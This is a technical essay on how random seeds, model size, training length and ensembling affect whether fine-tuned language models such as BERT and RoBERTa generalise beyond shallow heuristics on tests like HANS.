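Combining several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can average out only the variance from fine-tuning, so the variance from pretraining remains. The same limit applies to ensembles of reward models built this way, which score another model's answers during training.

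### What would settle the shares for HANS

To measure how much of the variation on HANS comes from each seed, researchers would need many pretraining seeds and several fine-tuning runs for each. Every run should start with a new random output layer and adjust all the weights, as in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. Researchers should calculate the variance from each seed separately for each sentence construction, because an average over all of HANS would hide the large differences on the swaps. Using the same fine-tuning seeds with every pretrained model would also show whether some fine-tuning seeds work well with all the models or only with particular pretrained weights.

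The number of pretraining seeds is the main limit on precision. Suppose the pretraining seed truly accounted for 35% of the variation and scores followed bell curves. A grid of 25 pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning runs each would typically give a 95% interval of about 18% to 56%. Using 20 fine-tuning runs per seed would quadruple the fine-tuning compute but narrow the interval only to about 23% to 52%.

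The agreement rates above come from a grid of this kind, in which Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of 25 pretrained models five times. On the half of HANS where the heuristics fail, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. But they only plot the scores and don't split the variance between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and agreement on single answers isn't enough to calculate that split for total scores. Anyone with the 125 scores for each construction could calculate it. Zhong and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on HANS, with ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, and released their models and predictions.

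Until someone calculates pretraining's share of the variation on subject-object swaps, McCoy and colleagues' results put a rough limit on it. If the fine-tuning SD of 17 points in their runs is typical of other pretraining seeds, a pretraining share of 90% would require the seeds' average scores to have an SD of 51 points, which is impossible because scores between 0% and 100% can't have an SD above 50 points. A share of 74%, as in Yang and Park's random sample, would require an SD of about 28 points, which is possible but very large.

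The weak point of this argument is that Google's released BERT may be a borderline case on the swaps. It is unusual on at least two other tests, scoring higher than all 25 of Sellam and colleagues' models on QQP and lower than all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Differences in the training recipe may explain some of this.

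## Whether larger and better-pretrained models diverge less

BERT and its pretraining corpus are small by current standards, so its 100 runs may show only how a weak model behaves. A stronger model could have higher average OOD accuracy, less variation in OOD scores between seeds, or more agreement between runs on individual questions. One of these can improve without the others, since runs with equal accuracy can still give different answers.

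### How a ceiling can hide divergence

The spread is easy to misread because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to vary. If the runs' average accuracy is p, the variance of their scores cannot exceed

p(1 − p)

This limit is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Runs reach it only if each one scores either 0% or 100%. Real runs stay below it, and the fraction of the limit that they reach, ρ, shows how strongly the seed moves a run's answers together:

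SD = √(ρ p(1 − p))

For BERT on subject-object swaps, ρ is about 0.19. If ρ stayed at 0.19 and only the average changed, the SD would be 22 points at an average of 50%, 13 points at 90% and 4 points at 99%. The spread would shrink even though the seed mattered as much as before. The spread also shrinks near 0%, where every run follows the heuristic. Comparing models fairly therefore means checking whether the spread shrank by more than the change in the average predicts. This standard is rough because ρ may change as a model improves.

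### RoBERTa and BERT on the same test

In the closest comparison, a master's thesis titled *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) fine-tuned the standard-size RoBERTa on MNLI 30 times with different seeds. He used the training settings of McCoy and colleagues and compared his results with the published answers from their 100 BERT runs. RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same number of weights here, so the comparison tests better pretraining, not size.

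The table covers HANS pairs where the heuristic fails. The last column shows the SD RoBERTa would have if its ρ were the same as BERT's.

| Construction | BERT, mean (SD) | RoBERTa, mean (SD) | RoBERTa's SD if only the mean had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% (17) | 91% (6) | 12 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% (18) | 83% (5) | 14 |
| Relative clause | 33% (14) | 77% (6) | 13 |
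| Conjunction | 45% (15) | 67% (8) | 14 |
| Passive | 1% (1) | 18% (10) | 4 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 12% (7) | 50% (7) | 11 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 7% (4) | 46% (9) | 8 |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 17% (8) | 54% (9) | 11 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 6% (4) | 17% (10) | 6 |

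RoBERTa's average is higher in every row. On the swaps, its worst run (67%) beat BERT's best (66%). In the first four rows, the spread across runs also fell to about half the size expected from the ceiling effect, or less. This is clearest for conjunctions, where RoBERTa's average of 67% leaves almost as much room for variation as BERT's 45%. Better pretraining seems to have made the runs more alike on these constructions.

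On passives, the spread grew instead. BERT's runs all failed, scoring from 0% to 4%, while RoBERTa's ranged from 1% to 41% because RoBERTa had become good enough at passives for the seed to matter. The spread also grew on the sentences with "probably" and on those like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", and it changed little in the remaining two rows. On a few other constructions, both models still scored close to 0% under every seed, so their runs agreed only because they all failed. Better pretraining seems to have changed which sentences depend on the seed, but it didn't end the dependence.

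On ordinary data, RoBERTa runs agreed with each other less than BERT runs did. RoBERTa averaged 86% on MNLI and BERT 84%, but of the pairs that at least one of two runs got wrong, both RoBERTa runs got only about half wrong, compared with two thirds for BERT. By these figures, one run is right and the other wrong on about 6% of all pairs for BERT and about 9% for RoBERTa. Diender suggests that BERT's runs all picked up the same accidental patterns in the training data, while RoBERTa's found better but more varied strategies. He also warns that he trained the RoBERTa runs on different types of graphics processor, which may have added to the disagreement. Their average is a point or more below what other researchers got from the same model, so his training setup may have been less than ideal.

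His agreement scores for HANS are harder to use, because the one for RoBERTa seems inconsistent with its accuracies. The scores are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On pairs where the constituent heuristic fails, kappa was 0.57 for BERT and 0.87 for RoBERTa. Given RoBERTa's average accuracy on those pairs, a kappa of 0.87 would mean that two runs disagree on about 5% of them. But the runs' accuracies on the separate constructions differ so much that two runs should disagree on at least about 7%.

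### Size and the heuristics

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned models of many sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The table gives averages over both halves of HANS, so a model that always follows the heuristic scores 50%.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Runs | MNLI | HANS | SD on HANS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tiny | 4 | 5 | 67.4% | 50.0% | 0.02 |
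| BERT, mini | 11 | 10 | 76.3% | 52.3% | 0.3 |
| BERT, small | 29 | 5 | 78.4% | 51.1% | 0.3 |
| BERT, medium | 42 | 5 | 80.0% | 52.0% | 0.4 |
| BERT, standard | 110 | 16 | 84.0% | 69.0% | 4.0 |
| BERT, large | 340 | 3 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 125 | 10 | 87.5% | 77.7% | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, large | 355 | 3 | 90.0% | 82.1% | 1.0 |

BERT improved by more than 12 points on MNLI from the tiny to the medium size, but hardly at all on HANS. Runs of these small models look very stable because they all follow the heuristic. The spread between runs is widest in standard-size BERT, which follows the heuristic only partly, and narrower in the stronger models. Someone who compared only the medium and standard sizes would conclude that larger models diverge more.

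The drop from 4.0 points for the standard BERT (16 runs) to 1.7 for the standard RoBERTa (10 runs) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with the thesis. The figures for the large models are much less reliable because they come from three runs each. *AQLoRA* (2026) shows how poorly three runs can measure spread. In its comparison of two fine-tuning methods on a small language model, the variance under one method was 71 times the variance under the other after three runs of each. The ratio fell to 1.9 with a fourth run of each and to 1.2 with six.

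The model size at which seeds matter most also depends on the training program. The table shows results from Bhargava and colleagues' own program, with which the standard BERT was the least stable model. With a widely used public program, the standard BERT still mostly followed the heuristic and barely varied across seeds, averaging 54.0% on HANS with an SD of 0.8 points. The large BERT averaged 72.0%, with an SD of 2.0 points. Switching programs changed the standard BERT's average by 15 points, much more than a typical change of seed did.

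The number of weights alone also does not determine how well a model does. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, averaged 69.2% on HANS with only 11 million weights. RoBERTa matched the large BERT with about a third as many weights. But the researchers had only one pretrained copy of each model, and they concede that this RoBERTa may have turned out better than this BERT by chance.

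Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, confirm that the average improves with size. After six passes over MNLI, median accuracy on examples where the lexical overlap heuristic fails was 43.5% for the standard BERT and 68.0% for the large one. For RoBERTa, it rose from 76.8% to 92.4%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs rose by only one or two points. But size hardly helped RoBERTa on the reordered questions in PAWS, where its accuracy on examples with misleading overlap was 21.9% at the standard size and 23.9% at the large size. Each median comes from six runs that differed in learning rate as well as seed, so the results don't cleanly measure seed variation.

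They also suggest that the gain may come from larger models being better at learning from rare cases, such as the MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. When they tested the pretrained models on 3,000 new sentences, the larger versions were only 4–8% better at predicting words in common kinds of sentence, but 15–33% better in improbable ones. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right words higher probability. The experiment does not directly test whether learning from rare cases explains the gain.

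None of this shows that larger models agree more on individual questions. Zhong and colleagues found that larger BERT models had lower variance from the pretraining seed but not from the fine-tuning seed. Jordan even found a wider spread in the larger BERT on the paraphrase task MRPC.

### Fifty pretraining runs

To see how the pretraining seed's effect changes with size, van der Wal and colleagues compared ten Pythia pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Larger models were more accurate, except on four tests where every size did little better than guessing. At each size, accuracy was similar under nearly every seed. The models also learned in similar phases. Small classifiers used to detect grammar and word meaning in the models' representations did about equally well across seeds, and most of their improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000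 of the 143,000 pretraining steps.

But the runs often disagreed about individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs of the same size ended at a kappa of about 0.5. If a test offers four answers and the models choose each about equally often, two runs with that kappa give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were then choosing the same wrong default answer, which would make the high agreement a sign that the models had not learned much yet.

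The two outliers, whose accuracy was more than two SDs from the average for their size, were both among the ten largest models. If outliers were equally likely at every size, this would happen about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that bad runs become more common with size, and it gives no reason to think that they disappear. The researchers summarized each model's weights at many points in pretraining and found that the outliers had diverged from the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. A developer could in principle use this as a warning, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time most of the compute has been used.

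Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that runs assign to the next word or part of a word. If one run gives word w the probability p(w) and another gives it q(w), their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)]

The divergence between two runs is zero when their predicted probabilities are identical. Runs with different seeds started out alike because they all gave nearly uniform predictions. They then converged sharply, diverged sharply and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "of" than for rare words and words with more content.

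This is the best evidence that greater size makes separately pretrained models more alike in detail. But it is about how they predict text, and Yang and Park found that two networks can make nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text and still learn very different things from fine-tuning.

### When runs fall into two groups

An average and an SD can both mislead if some runs learn a skill and others don't. Suppose a share q of the runs succeed, with average accuracy s, and the rest fail, with average accuracy f. Then

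mean = qs + (1 − q)f

variance between the groups = q(1 − q)(s − f)²

If successful runs score 100% and failed runs 0%, the standard deviation is 30 points when a tenth of the runs succeed, 50 points when half do, and 30 points when nine tenths do. The average score rises steadily with the share of runs that succeed. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see failures at sizes where fewer than about half the runs succeed and successes at larger sizes, as though the skill had appeared suddenly.

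In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains many emergent capabilities, skills that seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. They trained small networks from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. No run with fewer than three layers succeeded. At three layers, some runs suddenly did very well while others still failed. As the networks grew further, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. The most common score still jumped suddenly, but at a larger size than the one where runs first succeeded.

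The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst-predicted digit, a measure that changes smoothly. They are therefore not just a product of marking the whole answer wrong when one digit is wrong. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges as the networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment bears most directly on whether runs learn different rules. It uses McCoy, Frank and Linzen's question task, in which a network can follow either the main-verb rule or the first-auxiliary rule. The researchers trained 80 networks of each size from scratch. With three layers, scores on the diagnostic sentences formed a single cluster around 70%, and few networks reached 100%. Scores varied more with six layers, where most networks scored 100% but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues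 conclude that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. The larger ones applied one rule consistently, but which one depended on the seed.

This is a reason for caution about extrapolating from BERT, whose runs seemed to mix the rules to varying degrees rather than each follow one. Runs of a larger model might mix rules less and so split more cleanly. But these networks were not pretrained on ordinary text, and such pretraining might have biased them toward the same rule. Changing the training data changed the share of networks in each group but eliminated neither group. Even when every sentence meant to teach sentence structure favored the main-verb rule, some networks learned the other one.

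The same researchers tested pretrained language models. To save compute, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training 80 copies of each. The training text was news mixed with questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or more.

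Greater size seems to have made an uncertain outcome reliable. However, the larger model also trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so longer training may explain part of the difference. With less MMLU in the mixture, the larger model's runs also split into two groups. Learning an answer format is also quite different from choosing between two rules that fit the same data.

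### Models with more than a billion weights

Researchers often fine-tune larger models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

In Kirouane and Petrocheilos' experiment, the seed set the starting values of A and the order of the data. Training so few weights does not guarantee that runs stay close together. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using the same 15 seeds for both. On one model, the SDs of the two methods differed fivefold, and 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run. Those runs used learning rates fixed in advance. With learning rates selected for the task, every LoRA run was within a point of the median for full fine-tuning. A wide spread may therefore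 come from a poor setting and not from LoRA itself.

On ordinary tests, fine-tuned models of this size can be very consistent. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that LoRA training runs of a 7-billion-weight model, differing only in their seeds, gave different answers to between 16 and 32 of 1,000 test questions. Even so, the seed was enough to create a false result. With the original seed, the model appeared to improve steadily as training examples were added, but its average performance over three new seeds stayed flat.

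A large model can still be unstable when the training data are bad enough. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. One seed led to no loss of accuracy, another to a drop of 11% and a third to complete collapse. The paper suggests that the model was near a critical threshold, where small differences decide whether it learns to ignore the wrong labels. This resembles the borderline networks in Yang and Park's experiment, except that a collapsed run has failed to train rather than learned a rival rule.

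The seed may not cause all of the variation. *AQLoRA* reports a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. The software allowed the order of some calculations to vary, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow during training. Researchers would need to repeat some runs with the same seed before attributing the whole spread to it.

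The largest model in these comparisons, used by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, has 36 billion weights, but nothing indicates that their Greek test distinguishes between rules that fit the same training data. For HANS, the largest model with a published seed spread seems to be RoBERTa-large, with 355 million weights and only three runs. Yang and Park's OOD test with invented people covered models of up to 410 million weights and ten pretraining seeds. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team has pretrained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each from different seeds but has not released them. Fine-tuning each of these several times on MNLI would test whether the spread on HANS keeps shrinking at a much larger size, and whether the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed causes the remaining spread.

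## Whether longer training brings runs to the same rule

McCoy and colleagues stopped fine-tuning each of their 100 BERT runs after three passes over MNLI. Perhaps all the runs were moving toward the same rule and some had got further than others. In that case, longer training would make them agree.

Longer training would bring runs to the same rule only if runs that switch to the better rule keep it. Suppose every run starts with a heuristic that scores 0% on a diagnostic set and has a 10% chance, in each pass over the data, of switching to a rule that scores 100%. After 7 passes, about half the runs have switched, and the standard deviation of their scores has risen from 0 to 50 points. After 40 passes, more than 98% have switched, and the standard deviation has fallen to 12 points. But if runs also have a 5% chance of switching back in each pass, the share with the better rule levels off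 at two thirds, and the standard deviation stays at 47 points.

### Grokking

The best-known case of late learning is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later learns to answer new examples of the same kind. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of equations, such as those for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it.

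In their main example, the network trained on half the table. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but did barely better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master it. The delay was longer with less data. When the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the delay five to eight times as long. For some operations, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

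Delayed OOD generalization is a late rise in accuracy on examples that differ from the training data, after in-distribution accuracy has levelled off. A developer can see that a network has not yet grokked, because it fails on ordinary held-out examples. But a network that has not yet generalized OOD can already do well on those examples, so the developer has no sign from the usual tests that it needs more training.

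The two are not completely distinct. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that a mismatch between training and test data is a key cause of grokking. They produced grokking by including too few examples of some subcategories in the training data. If they are right, even the held-out examples in a grokking experiment may differ somewhat from the training examples.

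Seeds affect when grokking happens. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, fine-tuned a language model with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10. All ten runs learned it, but their accuracy on new problems jumped anywhere between about pass 320 and pass 760. A researcher who stopped at pass 500 would have concluded that the seed determined whether the model learned to add.

On harder problems, some runs did not succeed within the budget of 1,200 to 1,500 passes. Ootani used problems of the form *ab + cd* modulo 10, of which there are 10,000. With 2,000 in the training set, 4 of 10 runs reached 70% accuracy on new problems, his threshold for success. With 3,000, all 10 did. More varied data therefore made the runs agree when a fixed number of passes had not been enough. The seed also determined which problems went into the training set, so some runs may have had better examples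 than others.

Even the seed did not fully determine the outcome. When Ootani repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the rounding of the calculations, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. The study is a single-author preprint on a model far too small to use language, and runs that failed might have succeeded later. Even so, the result weakens Hubinger's use of grokking as evidence that training reaches the same result whatever happens along the way.

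### Small networks that learn grammar late

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar delay on OOD tests for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained from scratch on three tasks. The first was McCoy, Frank and Linzen's question task, with its first-auxiliary and main-verb rules. The second was to change a past-tense verb to the present. The network could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, and both rules turn "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into "My zebra behind the peacock smiles". If "peacock" is plural, the subject rule gives "smiles" and the nearest-noun rule gives "smile". The third task was to close nested brackets correctly in patterns absent from the training data.

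Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps on the two grammar tasks and 400,000 on brackets. When in-distribution accuracy levelled off, average OOD accuracy was below 40% on questions and below 50% on verbs. By the end of training, it had risen to nearly 90% on questions and nearly 80% on verbs. Earlier researchers had reported less than 20% on these tests and concluded that transformers do not learn such rules. Murty and colleagues attribute those results partly to stopping training too soon.

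But longer training did not work for every network. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and counted how many runs ever exceeded 80% on the OOD test. On both grammar tasks, most runs at intermediate depths did, but few or none of the shallowest and deepest networks did. The count doesn't show whether runs stayed above 80% after reaching it.

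They also measured how closely each network's calculations matched a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. The match was closest in networks of the depth that generalized best. But in networks of every depth, including those that failed the OOD test, the best-matching trees moved toward the correct grammar during training. Learning sentence structure was evidently not enough to make a network use it when forming a question. Similarly, Warstadt and colleagues' models could represent grammatical features long before they preferred them.

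### How the training data affect whether runs settle

Averages over ten runs can make late learning look smoother than it is. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks with different seeds on the question task for 300,000 steps and tracked each one individually. In-distribution accuracy stayed steady and was nearly the same across runs. When the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the OOD test, so all were following the first-auxiliary rule. The runs then diverged, with many fluctuating widely between low and high OOD accuracy and some still fluctuating when training ended.

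They measured these swings by total variation, the average change in accuracy between one saved copy of the network and the next:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here T is the number of saved copies, one for every 2,000 steps, or 150 in all. Total variation is about 0.007 for a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there, and about 0.6 for a run that alternates between 20% and 80%.

The result depended largely on the statements that the networks learned to copy in addition to the question task. Qin and colleagues varied these statements. In a center-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates the subject from its verb, so the network has to keep track of the subject across that clause to predict the verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the clause comes at the end, and nearby words are usually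 enough. The questions in the training data fitted both rules in every case.

| Statements that the networks copied | Result on the OOD questions |
|---|---|
| None, or only right-branching ones | No run learned the main-verb rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Runs consistently followed the first-auxiliary rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% center-embedded | Stable runs split between the two rules, and others kept swinging |
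| Only center-embedded ones | Most runs followed the main-verb rule |

When the networks copied only right-branching statements, they scored about 25% on the OOD questions, roughly chance, so they had not learned the first-auxiliary rule consistently either. Adding 1% of center-embedded statements made them consistently follow the wrong rule.

Across five mixtures of the two kinds of statement, every run with stable OOD accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%. This is the best evidence against the idea that all runs eventually reach the same rule. The stable runs at 0% had followed the wrong rule for much of a very long training period, with no sign of switching. However, the step size shrank steadily during training, so some networks may have stabilized because later steps were too small to change their rule.

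The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues trained networks on the same number of center-embedded statements but varied the number of distinct structures among them. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks were stable but had not learned a general rule. Networks trained on a single structure applied the main-verb rule to sentences with that structure or similar ones, and guessed on very different ones. With between 5 and 20 structures, many runs swung back and forth. With at least 50, the networks reliably settled on the main-verb rule.

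Qin and colleagues conclude that late learning and disagreement between seeds both occur because different parts of the training data favor different rules. If nearly all the data favor one rule, the networks learn it without much delay. MNLI may be a mixture of this kind for BERT, since a few hundred pairs contradict the overlap heuristic and thousands support it. But Qin and colleagues' networks had no pretraining and a vocabulary of only 72 words, and BERT's intermediate scores on HANS look more like the result of combining rules to varying degrees than of following a single rule, which would give 0% or 100%.

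### Longer fine-tuning of BERT

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes over MNLI instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Many of McCoy and colleagues' runs would therefore probably have improved on HANS with more training.

The rare pairs that contradict the heuristic can explain the delay. Tu and colleagues tracked non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes through the data to fall close to zero, much longer than the average loss over all pairs took. Suppose these pairs make up 0.2% of the data and have an average loss of 2, while the other pairs have an average loss of 0.3. The rare pairs then contribute only about 1% of the total loss, so they have little influence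 on the weights. If the loss on the other pairs drops to 0.01 while the loss on the rare pairs stays at 2, the rare pairs contribute nearly 30%. Training can then correct the heuristic, even though average accuracy has almost stopped changing.

This explanation also gives no obvious reason to expect further training to produce the better rule if nothing in the training data favors it, either directly or through a related task. Tu and colleagues' models scored close to chance on HANS after the researchers removed enough of the contradicting pairs, and none of Qin and colleagues' networks learned the main-verb rule without center-embedded statements.

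Longer fine-tuning raised BERT's average on HANS but did not bring the runs to similar scores. On the pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, Tu and colleagues' five runs probably still differed almost as much as McCoy and colleagues' shorter ones. Part of this spread could come from Tu and colleagues keeping the saved copy with the best MNLI accuracy from each run, since those copies may have come from different passes through the training data. But when Zhou, Nie and colleagues chose each run's best copy using most of HANS itself, the spread hardly shrank, so differences in stopping time probably don't explain most of it. Continuing all 100 runs for 20 passes and testing them after each pass would give a much clearer answer.

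### Why the best in-distribution checkpoint can be too early

Developers often save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. To save compute, they may also stop training once that accuracy has not improved for a while. With BERT on MNLI, this could stop a run after about five passes, when accuracy on HANS is still rising.

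Letting the run continue and then picking the best checkpoint avoids that problem, but the choice among the later checkpoints is close to random. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good at MNLI, but on 5% of the 9,815 held-out pairs exactly one of them is right. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points from chance alone. A developer could therefore choose one over the other because of a chance lead of a tenth of a point, even though the two might differ by several points on HANS.

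A developer who knows which heuristic to worry about can use a diagnostic set to choose a checkpoint, as long as a separate set is available for the final test. Without a diagnostic set, if OOD accuracy tends to rise late, training for a fixed long period is safer than stopping early. But in Yang and Park's city experiment, even one of the best runs lost much of its OOD accuracy by the end of ordinary fine-tuning.

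### Long fine-tuning of newer models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found late improvement in much larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested it on mathematics and other subjects. The table gives mean scores over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

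| Passes over the data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| ¼ | 68.2% (0.5) | 29.3% (0.9) | 15.5% (0.6) | 35.6% (0.5) |
| 1 | 90.6% (1.0) | 46.1% (2.5) | 42.0% (1.1) | 58.2% (2.3) |
| 2 | 93.4% (0.2) | 51.7% (0.9) | 48.2% (0.4) | 61.7% (1.6) |
| 8 | 95.3% (0.2) | 63.4% (0.8) | 54.5% (0.6) | 68.4% (0.7) |

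After one pass, the model seemed to have learned mathematics but become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at both. Between the second pass and the eighth, MATH500 scores rose by only 2 points, while science scores rose by 12. Scores on a harder mathematics test rose by 11 points, so the model was still learning mathematics. Repetition itself seems to have helped. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over about 20,000.

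The three runs' scores fell and recovered together, and the runs agreed more closely on science after eight passes than after one. We would expect this if longer training brought runs to the same rule. But a sample of three can easily miss a minority of runs that behave differently, and science questions do not distinguish between two rules that fit the mathematics data equally well. The early fall happened because the model copied the length of the worked solutions without their method, and sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer. Its average answer to a science question grew from about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 23,000, and later shrank to 9,000.

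More training also did not help in every respect. Scores on most tests, including mathematics, eventually fell over 16 passes through the data with a high learning rate that never decreased. Even under the standard recipe, the fine-tuned models became more likely to comply with harmful requests while their reasoning improved.

### Whether a late change lasts

Similar questions arise in pretraining, where grokking is harder to define. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models see each text only about once, so they lack the long period of repetition that precedes grokking in small networks. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by separating grammar test items whose phrases had already occurred in the training text from those whose phrases had not. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy improved later on the unfamiliar items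 than on the familiar ones. The averages do not show whether the three runs improved at the same time.

A late improvement can also disappear. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from two families of openly released language models. In one test, a prompt contained subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. A model could do the arithmetic or continue the count. OLMo3-32B answered 81% of these final problems correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

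Wen and colleagues found such swings on several other tests of whether a model follows a shallow pattern. Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed steady, so the model had not become worse in general. The swings also appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers, and one more training step hardly changed the results. Larger models followed the shallow patterns less often, but on harder tasks they also switched back and forth.

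The choice of checkpoint also affected results after later fine-tuning. After the same training on mathematics, a checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on science questions, and one taken at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Wen and colleagues chose these two because one did especially well on the pattern tests and the other especially badly, so the gap between typical checkpoints is probably smaller.

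These results count against the idea that a model settles on the better rule if it trains long enough. They also suggest that some of what looks like a lucky pretraining seed could be a lucky stopping point, although they do not measure differences between pretraining seeds, because each model comes from one pretraining run and the four seeds only changed the examples in the prompts. In Yang and Park's small networks, the stopping point was mostly not the explanation, since networks that did well when fine-tuned from an earlier point in pretraining also tended to do well at the end.

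Wen and colleagues suspect that the most recent pretraining text determines which behavior a model shows when it has limited capacity for both. In a small trial, they continued pretraining OLMo3-32B on text from periods of the original run when its arithmetic answers had improved, and separately on text from periods when it had gone back to counting. Each selection kept the model's behavior steady in the expected direction, while with randomly chosen text its behavior kept fluctuating.

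## Whether ensembles and weight averaging remove the dependence on the seed

Longer training does not reliably lead runs to the same rule, so a developer might combine several runs instead. An ensemble combines the runs' predictions by a vote or an average. Weight averaging takes the mean of the runs' weights to form a single network. Either method could make the outcome depend less on the seed and improve accuracy on OOD data, but the first does not guarantee the second, because a procedure could produce the same wrong rule with every seed.

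### Voting among runs

On the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs averaged 28%. Suppose five runs each have a 28% chance of getting such a pair right, independently of each other, and the majority decides. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10(0.28)³(0.72)² + 5(0.28)⁴(0.72) + (0.28)⁵ ≈ 0.14

The vote is right only half as often as a single run, but it is more consistent. Two single runs would give the same answer to about 60% of the pairs, while two separate groups of five runs would agree on about 76%. With more runs in each group, the groups would come close to agreeing on the wrong answer every time.

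Voting helps when most runs are right. If each of five runs independently had a 60% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right 68% of the time. But in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy was at most 45% on each of the five constructions that test lexical overlap, so voting would probably lower the score on most of them. Averaging the runs' probabilities can give a different result from counting votes, because a minority of runs that strongly favor one answer can outweigh a majority that slightly favor another.

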